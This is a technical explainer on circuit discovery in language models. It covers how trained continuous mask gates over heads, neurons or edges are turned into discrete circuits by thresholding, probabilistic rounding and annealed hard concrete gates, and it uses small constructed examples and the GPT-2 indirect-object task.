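# From continuous mask scores to a discrete set of heads or neurons: thresholding, rounding and annealing

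## What a mask score is and what remains to be decided

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Much of this work on language models is circuit discovery, in which a researcher chooses one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and looks for the small set of parts, called a circuit, that produces it.

Some methods find circuits by training a mask, which is a set of adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 called gates. Each part that the model might do without has its own gate, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. Gradient descent adjusts the gates while the model's own weights stay fixed. At the end of training, the mask holds values like 0.97, 0.61 and 0.04, but a circuit must either include a part or leave it out. Rounding turns the values into a list of included parts, and it can change both which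 parts end up in the circuit and how well they reproduce the model.

### Components and a running example

Most language models today are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs all read from and add to a shared running vector called the residual stream. A neuron is a single number inside a head or MLP. An edge connects the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later one. Because all outputs go into the same stream, each head or MLP has an edge to every one downstream of it. Here, "component" means any head, neuron, whole block or edge that a researcher can keep or remove.

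The standard test case is a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong one is "John", the repeated subject. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour by hand to a circuit of 26 heads, which on its own kept 87% of that logit difference.

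GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers keep returning to this task because they can compare their results with the hand-traced circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly for that reason.

### Removing a component

Deleting a head does not work well, because later layers depend on receiving some input from it. Ablation means replacing the head's output with a substitute, and three substitutes are common.

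Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested that later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant offset. Mean ablation therefore uses the average output over a reference set of sentences. For this task, they built the reference set from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that the average preserves the sentence's grammar but not which name occurs twice. The remaining option uses the head's output from a single corrupted input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as the next word.

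The substitute affects which components a circuit needs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a very small transformer compiled from a known program. The program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one edge in it carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. A corrupted input has the same positions as the clean one, so replacing the edge's value with its value on the corrupted input changes nothing, and the edge drops out. Both results are correct for the substitute used, and a mask trained with one substitute identifies only the components needed under that substitute.

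### The search problem

With an ablation fixed, the problem is easy to write down. Let $C$ be a set of components, $p_{\text{full}}$ the full model's distribution over next words, and $p_C$ the distribution after ablating everything outside $C$. The aim is

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{C}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |C|\le k,$$

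where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $k$ is the budget, the largest circuit that the researcher will accept. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the goal in nearly this form, with the budget written as a minimum share of edges to remove.

Testing every set is infeasible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$ subsets, about $2\times10^{43}$. Fixing the size at 26 heads still leaves about $3\times10^{28}$ candidates, and testing a billion of them a second would take some 900 billion years. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in the same model, so the number of edge subsets has 9,781 digits.

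The budget also depends on what one counts. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), counts all the outgoing edges of every head in a circuit, and a proportional fraction of those edges when the circuit includes only some neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same count. By this count, a circuit made of whole heads can never be as small as one made of selected edges, so a 1% budget means rather different things for the two.

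One way to avoid the enumeration is to judge components one at a time. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal raises the divergence by less than a threshold. Judging components separately becomes a problem when one can do another's job. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. That is a reason to adjust all components together, as a mask does, but doing so doesn't guarantee a better circuit. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, a method that scores each edge separately from gradients generally performed better, though the mask method they tried was competitive where it could be run.

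### From a yes-or-no choice to a dial

Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change a little at a time, and membership of a set is not one. The relaxation replaces the choice with a mixture. If $m_i$ is the gate of component $i$, the rest of the model receives

$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{replacement}}.$$

At $m_i=1$ this is the component's own output, at $m_i=0$ it is the ablated version, and in between it is a blend of the two. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on the clean sentence and 0.4 on the corrupted one, and its effect is simply additive. With a gate of 0.7 it adds $0.7\times2.0+0.3\times0.4=1.52$. No circuit can produce that value from the head, because a circuit either includes the head, which adds 2.0, or ablates it, which leaves 0.4. Even a component's own output may differ from its output on the clean run because, as Hanna and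 colleagues note for hard circuits, the component computes it from its current inputs, which upstream ablations may already have changed.

Training then minimises the divergence plus a charge for size,

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = D(m) + \lambda\sum_i m_i ,$$

where $D(m)$ is the average divergence of the masked model from the full one and a larger $\lambda$ buys a smaller circuit. To keep each gate between 0 and 1, methods compute it from an unbounded gate parameter $w_i$. The simplest way is the sigmoid function, $m_i = 1/(1+e^{-w_i})$, which turns $-2$, 0 and 2 into 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

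Such masks came into circuit work through subnetwork probing. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tested whether the language model BERT already contained the means to do grammatical tasks such as labelling parts of speech. They trained a mask over its weights, setting the removed ones to zero, together with a small classifier on top. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits by dropping the classifier, training on the divergence from the full model and mixing in corrupted activations instead of zeros. Bhaskar and colleagues moved the gates from heads and blocks to edges. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, put gates on blocks, heads and neurons at once. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies learned masks to audio models.

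With a plain sigmoid gate, a score of 0.7 is the blend that training reached for that head, given the current values of all the other gates and the chosen $\lambda$. It is not the probability that the head belongs to the circuit, nor the share of the behaviour the head is responsible for. Retraining the gates with a different $\lambda$ can change the score even though the model stays the same.

### Measuring the loss from rounding

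Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. If $s$ is the score on the task, here the logit difference, the normalised form that Mueller and colleagues use is

$$f(C)=\frac{s(C)-s(\varnothing)}{s(\text{full})-s(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 or below 0 are possible. The hand-traced circuit scores 3.10 against the full model's 3.56, which is the 87% above. If the fully ablated model scored 0.5 instead of 0, the normalised figure would be $2.60/3.06$, or 85%.

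Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the full model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the circuit gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.12.

The two measures can rank circuits in opposite orders. Haider and colleagues ran several methods on indirect object identification. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, produced a circuit with a logit difference of 3.62 and a divergence of 0.17. DiscoGP, which masks both edges and individual weights, produced one with a logit difference of 8.75 and a divergence of 6.69. The DiscoGP circuit separates the two names far more sharply but matches the model much less closely.

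Either measure can be computed for the mask before and after rounding. Write $m^*$ for the trained soft mask, whose gates may take any value from 0 to 1, and $\hat m=R(m^*)$ for the hard mask that a rounding rule $R$ makes from it, with every gate exactly 0 or 1. The discretisation gap is

$$\Delta = D(\hat m)-D(m^*).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that rounding made the match worse. The formula omits the size penalty because rounding also changes the sum of the gates, and including that change would blur the comparison. In terms of faithfulness, the gap is $|1-f(\hat m)|-|1-f(m^*)|$, with absolute values because overshooting 1 is also an error. The name comes from work on networks built from logic gates, where *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses it for the difference between discrete and soft performance.

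The gap measures the harm done by rounding, so it is informative only alongside the hard mask's own score. If a soft mask with a divergence of 2.0 rounds to a hard mask with a divergence of 2.0, the gap is zero, even though both masks give poor circuits.

### What the researcher still has to choose

One way to avoid the problem is not to round. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a soft circuit, which gives each edge a real number instead of including or excluding it, partly because hard circuits can be so sensitive to the threshold. Soft circuits suit a study that compares whole circuits. They are less useful to someone who wants to examine the relevant heads one by one or claim that the other heads are not needed, and most published circuits are hard circuits.

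To get a hard circuit, the researcher has to decide how the gates behave during training. Plain sigmoid gates can settle at any value between 0 and 1. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that a continuous mask does not itself pick out a circuit, and that making it binary afterwards creates an inconsistency between training and testing. They train with a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with hard gates but uses the gradient of soft ones. Cao and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues, and Haider and colleagues all use hard concrete gates, which are random and can land exactly on 0 or 1.

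A rounding rule must also be chosen. If five heads have gates of 0.97, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.04, a cutoff at 0.5 keeps three of them, and a budget of two keeps two. Neither rule tests whether the head at 0.48 actually matters less than the one at 0.55. Masks on several levels need a further convention for how the levels interact. When a block's gate closes, Haider and colleagues also close the gates of all the neurons inside it, regardless of those gates' learned values.

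The last step is to test the rounded set itself on sentences held out from training, with a stated ablation and measure. The choice of ablation can favour one circuit over another. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with corrupted-input ablation beat those discovered with mean ablation, as they had expected, because their test also used corrupted inputs. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation on the hand-traced circuit, keeping the same heads, its faithfulness scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

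## Why a good soft mask can round to a bad set

Even the best possible soft mask can round to a poor circuit. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that learn which logic operation each unit should perform. It describes three gaps: the training gap between the trained soft network and the best soft one, the relaxation gap between the best soft network and the best discrete one, and the discretisation gap that appears when the soft network is converted to a discrete one. Better training is only sure to shrink the training gap.

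The examples in this section are all constructed, with numbers small enough to check by hand. The soft masks in the first three parts have no training gap, because calculus gives the best one directly. Every example uses the same cost,

$$L(m)=(1-y)^2+0.1\sum_i m_i ,$$

where $y$ is the masked model's output and 1 is the target. Squared error stands in for the divergence because it is easier to work out by hand. Below, "error" means the squared term alone and "cost" includes the charge for size.

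### Shared work

In this constructed example, three heads write the same signal and one copy of it is enough. The output is $y=\min(1,\,m_1+m_2+m_3)$, so it depends only on the sum of the gates, $S$. For $S<1$, the loss is $(1-S)^2+0.1S$, which is lowest at $S=0.95$. The squared error there is 0.0025 and the total loss is 0.0975. Gates that start at the same value receive the same gradient at every step, so they stay equal and finish at about 0.317 each.

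A cutoff at 0.5 removes all three heads, so the output drops from 0.95 to 0 and the error rises from 0.0025 to 1. Keeping any one head would have given an output of exactly 1 with a loss of 0.1, nearly as low as the soft mask's. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 keeps all three heads, which restores the output but makes the circuit three times as large as it needs to be.

Two heads are enough to cause the problem. Their gates would settle at 0.475 each, and a smaller size penalty would not lift them over the 0.5 cutoff. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the gates, that sum settles at $1-\lambda/2$, so each gate is below 0.5 for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty also can't favor one high gate over several low ones, because it depends only on their sum. One gate at 0.95 incurs the same penalty as three at 0.317. Penalizing the squares of the gates would make things worse by favoring the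 three gates, whose squares add up to 0.30, over the single gate, whose square is 0.90.

The outcome also depends on where training starts. Gates of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15 have the same total as the equal split, and therefore the same loss, but a cutoff at 0.5 keeps one head and gives a perfect circuit.

Choosing the largest value instead of using a cutoff can also fail when the options overlap. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example of a unit that mixes three logic operations on inputs A and B, with weights of 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the four possible inputs, the mixture outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B", but rounding to the largest weight gives "output A". Because the operations overlap, each one's weight understates how much of the unit's behaviour it accounts for. According to the paper, picking the largest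 works only when the options are exclusive and independent.

Language models contain alternative ways to do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask over GPT-2's edges on the name-completion task, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each set reached 100% accuracy with every other edge set to zero, but they had only 96 edges in common. The researchers also found a good set of just three edges, and could exclude any one of the three and still find another good set. These results show that the model has alternatives across which a soft mask could spread, but not that a soft mask would do so, because Chen and colleagues used hard gates in training.

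### A gate used as a volume control

Here the constructed model has two heads that partly cancel. One writes 2 and the other writes $-1$, so the full model's output is $2-1=1$. The four possible circuits are:

| Heads kept | Output | Error | Size charge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| the head that writes 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| the head that writes −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
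| both | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best circuit needs both heads, but a soft mask can reach a lower objective by turning the positive head down to about half. Setting the derivative of $(1-2a)^2+0.1a$ to zero gives $a=0.4875$, with the negative head's gate at 0 and an objective of about 0.049. Opening the negative head's gate from there would raise the objective, because it would increase both the error and the size penalty.

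No positive cutoff recovers the pair. A cutoff at 0.5 keeps neither head, and a cutoff at 0.4 keeps only the positive head, which gives a slightly higher objective value than keeping nothing. Keeping the two heads with the largest gates doesn't reliably help in a larger model, because many useless heads also have gates of 0 and the ranking cannot separate the negative head from them. A smaller size penalty doesn't help either, because for any positive $\lambda$ the best soft mask has gates of $0.5-\lambda/8$ and 0.

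*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues against training on blended activations with a simple size penalty, because gates are likely to get stuck at whatever magnitude suits the output instead of moving to 0 or 1. The paper also explains that a circuit should include components that work against the right answer if the goal is to match the full model rather than to do the task as well as possible. For example, Wang and colleagues' hand-traced circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name.

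### Mixed activations

A half-open gate passes on a blend of a component's own output and its replacement. In the edge masks that Bhaskar and colleagues train, each head or MLP has its own set of gates and adds up such blends from everything upstream. Early in training, a late layer of GPT-2 small may therefore receive a sum of more than a hundred blends that would not occur in any discrete circuit. Because later layers are nonlinear, the effect of a blend can fall outside the range between the effects of the original output and its replacement.

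In another constructed example, a head writes $x=1$ on the clean sentence, and ablation replaces this with $x=-1$. A gate of $m$ blends the two values into $x=2m-1$. A later MLP contains two neurons, one active when $x$ is positive and the other when $x$ is negative, which together produce $1-|x|$. The MLP outputs 0 when the head is fully on or fully ablated, but 1 when the gate is half open. The full model gets its answer from a separate head, which writes 1 straight to the output.

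The soft mask with the lowest objective value, about 0.049, sets the indirect head's gate to 0.4875 and the direct head's gate to 0. The direct head alone would be a perfect circuit with an objective value of 0.1, but no positive cutoff keeps it because its gate is 0. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps neither head, and a cutoff below 0.4875 keeps only the indirect head, whose signal vanishes when its gate is fully open.

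Normalisation distorts gates in a different way. Before each block of heads and each MLP, GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size, which undoes much of any turning down. For a simplified constructed version, let the stream consist of two numbers and divide both by its length. One head writes $10m$ into the first number, and everything else in the model contributes 1 to the second. The first number after rescaling, taken as the output, is

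$$y=\frac{10m}{\sqrt{100m^2+1}} .$$

The output is 0.995 with the gate fully open and still 0.92 with the gate at 0.235, which is roughly where the objective reaches its minimum of about 0.030. A cutoff at 0.5 then removes the head, even though the output is 0 without it. The head's low score comes from the rescaling and doesn't measure how much the output depends on the head.

The gate also affects signals that it does not control. Rescaling divides the whole stream by the same factor, so the second number becomes 0.10 when the gate is open and 0.39 when the gate is at 0.235. Any other gate trained alongside this one has therefore adapted to a signal about four times as strong as the one it will receive once this gate is rounded up to 1.

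*Optimal ablation for interpretability* learns the constant that replaces each removed component at the same time as it learns which components to remove. If a constant receives gradients through a partly open gate, it can drift towards a value that works well when blended with the component's output but badly when it fully replaces the component. The method therefore updates each constant only through edges whose gate is exactly 0.

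### Gates as coin flips

In all these examples, a blend has a low cost that none of the neighbouring circuits shares. One remedy is to train on hard masks only. Each gate becomes a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and training adjusts the probabilities to lower the average cost,

$$F(p)=\sum_{S}L(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i),$$

where $S$ runs over every possible set of components and $L(S)$ is the cost of keeping exactly that set. The function $F$ is the multilinear extension of $L$, so named because it is linear in each probability while the others stay fixed. A probability of 0.5 here means that the component is fully present in half of the draws and fully ablated in the rest.

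In the shared-work example, three gates of 1/3 used as a blend give an output of exactly 1, with a loss of 0.1. Used as probabilities of keeping each head, the same gates remove all three heads in $(2/3)^3$, or 29.6%, of draws. The average error is then 0.296 and the average size penalty is 0.1, so the expected loss is about 0.396, compared with 0.1 for always keeping exactly one head.

Training also separates the heads. The slope of $F$ in any one probability is the difference between keeping that component and ablating it, averaged over draws of the others:

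$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}=F(p\mid p_i=1)-F(p\mid p_i=0).$$

For the first of the three heads this equals $0.1-(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$. The more likely the other two are to be present, the less keeping this one helps. A head whose probability rises slightly above the others' therefore reduces the benefit of keeping them. With blended gates, all three heads receive the same gradient, whichever has the largest gate value.

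The false signal from the half-open gate also disappears. In that example, the indirect head contributes nothing in any draw, whether present or ablated, so its probability falls to 0 and the direct head's rises to 1.

### Fixing one gate at a time

Because $F$ is linear in each probability, its current value is a weighted average of its values at the two ends:

$$F(p)=p_i\,F(p\mid p_i=1)+(1-p_i)\,F(p\mid p_i=0).$$

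An average of two numbers can't be lower than both. Setting $p_i$ to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the lower expected cost therefore never raises that cost, whatever the other probabilities are. Doing this for each gate in turn produces a hard mask whose cost is no higher than the initial expected cost.

With three probabilities of 1/3, the starting cost is 0.396. Fixing the first head at 1 would lower the cost to 0.167, and fixing the head at 0 would raise the cost to 0.511, so the procedure keeps the head. The second and third heads are now redundant. Removing them lowers the cost to 0.133 and then to 0.1, the lowest any circuit can reach.

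The mathematics is much older than circuit discovery. Rosenberg (1972), in *Optimization and Non-Linear Programming*, stated that if a polynomial is linear in each variable, minimising it over a whole cube is equivalent to minimising it over the corners. Randomised algorithms use the same step, called the "method of conditional expectation". Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, illustrate it with the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning every point by a fair coin flip cuts half of the links on average. Fixing the points one by one, each in the group that gives the higher expected number of cut links, guarantees that at least half are cut. Karalias and Loukas replace the fair coins with probabilities from a trained neural network and fix the points in order of decreasing probability.

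The order in which heads are fixed can change the result. In the constructed example with heads that write 2 and $-1$, let both probabilities be 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 1.6. If the procedure starts with the positive head, it keeps it, because that lowers the expected cost to 0.65. It then keeps the negative head too, for a final cost of 0.2. If it starts with the negative head, it removes it, because the expected cost is 1.05 without that head and 2.15 with it. The positive head alone overshoots, so the procedure removes that too and ends with no heads at a cost of 1. Both final costs are below 1.6, as guaranteed, but the second is five times the first.

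In *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*, Bu, Jo and colleagues (2024) reduce this dependence by comparing every possible single change at each step and making the best one. In the two-head example, their rule keeps the positive head first and finds the pair. They prove that the final set is also a local minimum, meaning that adding or removing any one component would not lower its cost. This guarantee is still fairly weak, because the empty set is a local minimum in this example too, since adding either head alone raises the cost.

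Their rule also takes a lot of computation. Done naively, it needs two evaluations per component at every step, or 288 for the heads of GPT-2 small and 64,982 for its edges. Bu and colleagues avoid most of that work by deriving formulas, for particular graph problems, that give the effect of each change on the expected loss. No such formula is available for a language model, so the researcher has to estimate each expected loss from random masks. The guarantee then holds only approximately, because sampling error can make the worse of a component's two values, 0 or 1, look better.

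### What coin flips leave unsolved

Training on coin flips can still end at a poor solution. In the two-head example, following the gradient in small steps leads to keeping both heads if both probabilities start at 0.5, but to the empty set, with an objective value of 1, if they start at 0.3. Keeping the negative head lowers the objective only while the positive head's probability is above 0.775. From 0.3, the negative head's probability falls to 0 before the positive head's probability reaches 0.775. The positive head's probability then falls to 0 as well, because keeping that head alone gives a slightly higher objective than keeping neither.

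Training can also stall when three heads are identical. If their probabilities start equal and the gradients are exact, the probabilities stay equal and stop at about 0.684 each, where the expected loss is 0.237. Noise from random sampling would normally break the tie, because any small difference between the heads would grow, but a run that ends early may stop near this point.

Applying one cutoff to all the probabilities at once can raise the objective. With three probabilities of 0.684, a cutoff at 0.5 keeps every head and raises the objective from 0.237 to 0.3. With three of 1/3, it keeps none and raises the objective from 0.396 to 1. Fixing the gates one at a time reaches 0.1 in both cases, because each gate is set based on those already fixed. This procedure can also fail when applied to an ordinary soft mask. If the gates of 0.4875 and 0 from the volume-control example are treated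 as probabilities, it removes both heads.

Getting usable gradients is a separate problem. In *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Yin, Ho and colleagues (2020) apply the coin-flip idea to choosing variables for a regression. They note that the gradient often has no closed form, so they estimate it by sampling. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) reports high variance when training with discrete random gates. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* found a standard sampling estimator poor for circuits, because an edge's gradient varied mostly with which other edges happened to be present.

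The alternative in that paper, uniform gradient sampling, brings back a few half-open gates. The difference in loss between keeping and removing an edge equals the average slope of the loss as the edge's gate moves from 0 to 1. The method therefore sets some gates to values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, measures the slopes there, and leaves the rest at 0 or 1. It assumes that half-open gates have little effect on one another when there are few of them, and it samples undecided gates this way more often than nearly decided ones.

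On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220 from the full model. This divergence was 48% lower than that of the best circuit of comparable size from ACDC, which removes edges one by one. All but a handful of the probabilities generally ended close to 0 or 1, so the exact cutoff mattered little. With hard concrete gates, which are also random but can take values between 0 and 1, many gate parameters stayed near zero even after 10,000 batches. This suggests that estimates of the coin-flip gradient can be good enough to push most probabilities close to 0 or 1, but it doesn't establish that the resulting set is the best one.

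### Rounding to a fixed budget

Moving each gate to its better end may keep more components than the budget allows. Karalias and Loukas handle such limits by adding a penalty to the objective for any set that violates them. Bu and colleagues make the penalty grow with the distance between the set's size and the nearest allowed size. The one-at-a-time guarantee then applies to the sum of the objective and the penalty, so a penalty that is too small can still leave a circuit over budget.

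Pipage rounding instead keeps the sum of the gates fixed. It takes two undecided gates and raises one while lowering the other by the same amount, until at least one of them reaches 0 or 1. *Online Two-Stage Submodular Maximization* (2025) sets out the steps for a simple size limit. With gates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 and a budget of two, the first pair can move to 1 and 0.3, or to 0.3 and 1. The randomized version chooses between these with probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7, which keeps each gate's average value unchanged. The remaining gates, at 0.3 and 0.7, then become either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the circuit has exactly two components.

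*Dependent Randomized Rounding for Matroid Polytopes and Applications* (Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen, 2009) introduced a variant called swap rounding. It writes the fractional solution as a weighted mixture of sets of the allowed size, then merges them two at a time by randomly swapping one member for another until a single set remains. The procedure needs only the gates and the budget and never evaluates the function it is supposed to preserve, as *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) points out for the random form of pipage rounding.

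Both kinds of rounding choose a set without measuring the value being maximised, so their guarantee needs a strong assumption about that value. It must be submodular, which means that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. The expected value after rounding is then at least as high as the coin-flip average before it. Chekuri and colleagues also bound the chance that swap rounding falls far below that average, but only for functions where adding a component never lowers the value.

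Circuits need not satisfy either condition. The three identical heads do have diminishing returns, since a second copy adds nothing to the output. The heads that write 2 and $-1$ do not, because adding the negative head raises the cost by 3.1 if the circuit is empty but lowers it by 0.9 if the positive head is already there. Suppose the budget is one head and the probabilities are 0.875 for the positive head and 0.125 for the negative one. The expected cost is then 1.04, but the two one-head circuits have costs of 1.1 and 4.1, so rounding to one head always makes the result worse. The expected cost is lower because about 11% of the random draws contain both heads, which the budget does not allow.

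## Random gates and falling temperatures

Randomly setting each gate to exactly 0 or 1 keeps half-open gates out of training, but the gradients are noisy. A common compromise lets gates take values between 0 and 1 during training but pushes them towards 0 or 1. One way to do this is to add fresh random noise to every gate at each step. Another is annealing, which makes the gates switch more sharply as training goes on.

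### The hard concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced the hard concrete gate in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* to remove neurons from image classifiers during training. They wanted a gate that could reach exactly 0 and still receive useful gradients. An earlier random gate, the concrete gate, always stays strictly between 0 and 1. They also objected that straight-through estimators give biased gradients.

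Training adjusts one gate parameter per component, written $\log\alpha$. At every step the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u-\ln(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar s=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ is the temperature and $z$ is the gate. Louizos and colleagues set $\gamma=-0.1$, $\zeta=1.1$ and $\beta=2/3$. The sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1, and the next step stretches that range to $(-0.1, 1.1)$. Clipping then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

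With $\log\alpha=-1$, sampled $u$ values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 give gates of 0, 0.12, 0.93 and 1. The same component can be fully ablated at one step and almost fully present at another, so the other gates cannot adapt to a fixed blend.

The chance that a gate is non-zero has a simple formula. The gate is above 0 when $1.2s-0.1>0$, which means $s>1/12$. The inverse of the sigmoid turns 1/12 into $\ln(1/11)=-2.398$, so the condition becomes

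$$\ln u-\ln(1-u)>-\log\alpha-2.398\,\beta .$$

The left side follows the logistic distribution, which exceeds any value $t$ with probability $\sigma(-t)$. Therefore

$$P(z\neq0)=\sigma(\log\alpha+2.398\,\beta)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

At $\beta=2/3$ this is $\sigma(\log\alpha+1.599)$. The same steps give $\sigma(\log\alpha-1.599)$ for the chance that the gate is exactly 1.

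The size penalty in training is the sum of each gate's probability of being non-zero, which is the expected number of open gates. Turning a gate down to a low but steady value therefore does not reduce the penalty, unlike in the volume-control example, where the penalty depended on the gate's value. Blends still occur, with about 66% of draws falling strictly between 0 and 1 at $\log\alpha=0$.

### Three cutoffs for one trained mask

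After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and use the gate

$$\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha)-0.1)\big).$$

Many of these gates are fractions. That does no harm in their setting, because they multiply the fraction into the network's weights. Circuit discovery needs one more step, and at least three rules have a reasonable claim to be that step:

- Keep the component if the noise-free gate is above 0. This requires $\sigma(\log\alpha)>1/12$, so the cutoff on $\log\alpha$ is −2.40.
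- Keep the component if its gate is non-zero in more than half of the random draws. At a temperature of 2/3, the cutoff is −1.60.
- Keep the component if the noise-free gate is above 0.5. This requires $\sigma(\log\alpha)>0.5$, so the cutoff is 0.

The rules disagree for any component between −2.40 and 0:

| $\log\alpha$ | Noise-free gate | Chance of non-zero | Noise-free gate above 0 | Usually non-zero | Noise-free gate above 0.5 |
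|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.043 | 0.401 | keep | remove | remove |
| −1 | 0.223 | 0.645 | keep | keep | remove |
| 0.5 | 0.647 | 0.891 | keep | keep | keep |

If a model had only these three components, the same training run would yield a circuit of three, two or one.

The component at −1 is particularly hard to classify as kept or removed. Its gate is non-zero in 64.5% of draws, but it averages only about 0.29 and is exactly 1 in about 7% of draws. Keeping the component therefore gives the rest of the model a full-strength signal that rarely occurred in training, while removing it takes away a signal that was at least partly present most of the time. The gate parameter alone is not enough to determine which choice does less damage.

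The two rules give different cutoffs, −2.40 and −1.60, because Louizos and colleagues leave the temperature out of the noise-free formula. Setting $u=0.5$ in the training formula makes the noise zero and leaves $\sigma(\log\alpha/\beta)$, but they use $\sigma(\log\alpha)$. With the temperature included, the gate at $\log\alpha=-1$ would be 0.119 instead of 0.223, and it would rise above 0 at −1.60, so the two rules would always agree.

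### Rounding blocks, heads and neurons together

Haider and colleagues apply the "usually non-zero" rule in their multi-granular method. They fix the temperature at 0.66 and keep a component when $\log\alpha>\beta\ln(-\gamma/\zeta)$, a cutoff of −1.58. Their training loss combines the divergence from the full model, a penalty when the right answer does not beat the wrong one by a set margin, and the expected number of open gates. They scale this last term separately for each kind of component so that the thousands of neuron gates do not outweigh the gates on heads and blocks.

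Under their rule, a closed block also closes everything inside it, so a small change in one block's parameter can determine whether thousands of neurons are removed. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,840 neuron gates under this scheme, 3,072 in its hidden layer and 768 at its output. If the block's own parameter ends at −1.7, its gate is non-zero in 47% of draws, and rounding removes the block and all 3,840 neurons, even if training left many of their gates wide open. At −1.5, the block's gate is non-zero in 52% of draws, and rounding keeps the block and every neuron whose own gate is above the cutoff.

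On the name task in GPT-2 small, the rounded circuit keeps 34 of the 144 heads and removes half of the attention blocks and half of the MLP blocks. It ranks the right name above the wrong one in 95.8% of sentences, and its divergence from the full model is 0.47. Edge Pruning has a lower divergence of 0.17, but it keeps more heads and every MLP block.

Despite the random noise in training, Haider and colleagues found highly consistent choices of heads in Llama 3.2-1B across five runs that started the mask from different random settings. The selection was more sensitive to the weight on the size penalty. Performance stayed stable up to a weight of 0.975 for GPT-2 and about 0.85 for the Llama model, then fell sharply. Neither check varied the cutoff, so they don't show whether −1.58 was the best place to round.

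### Papers write the temperature differently

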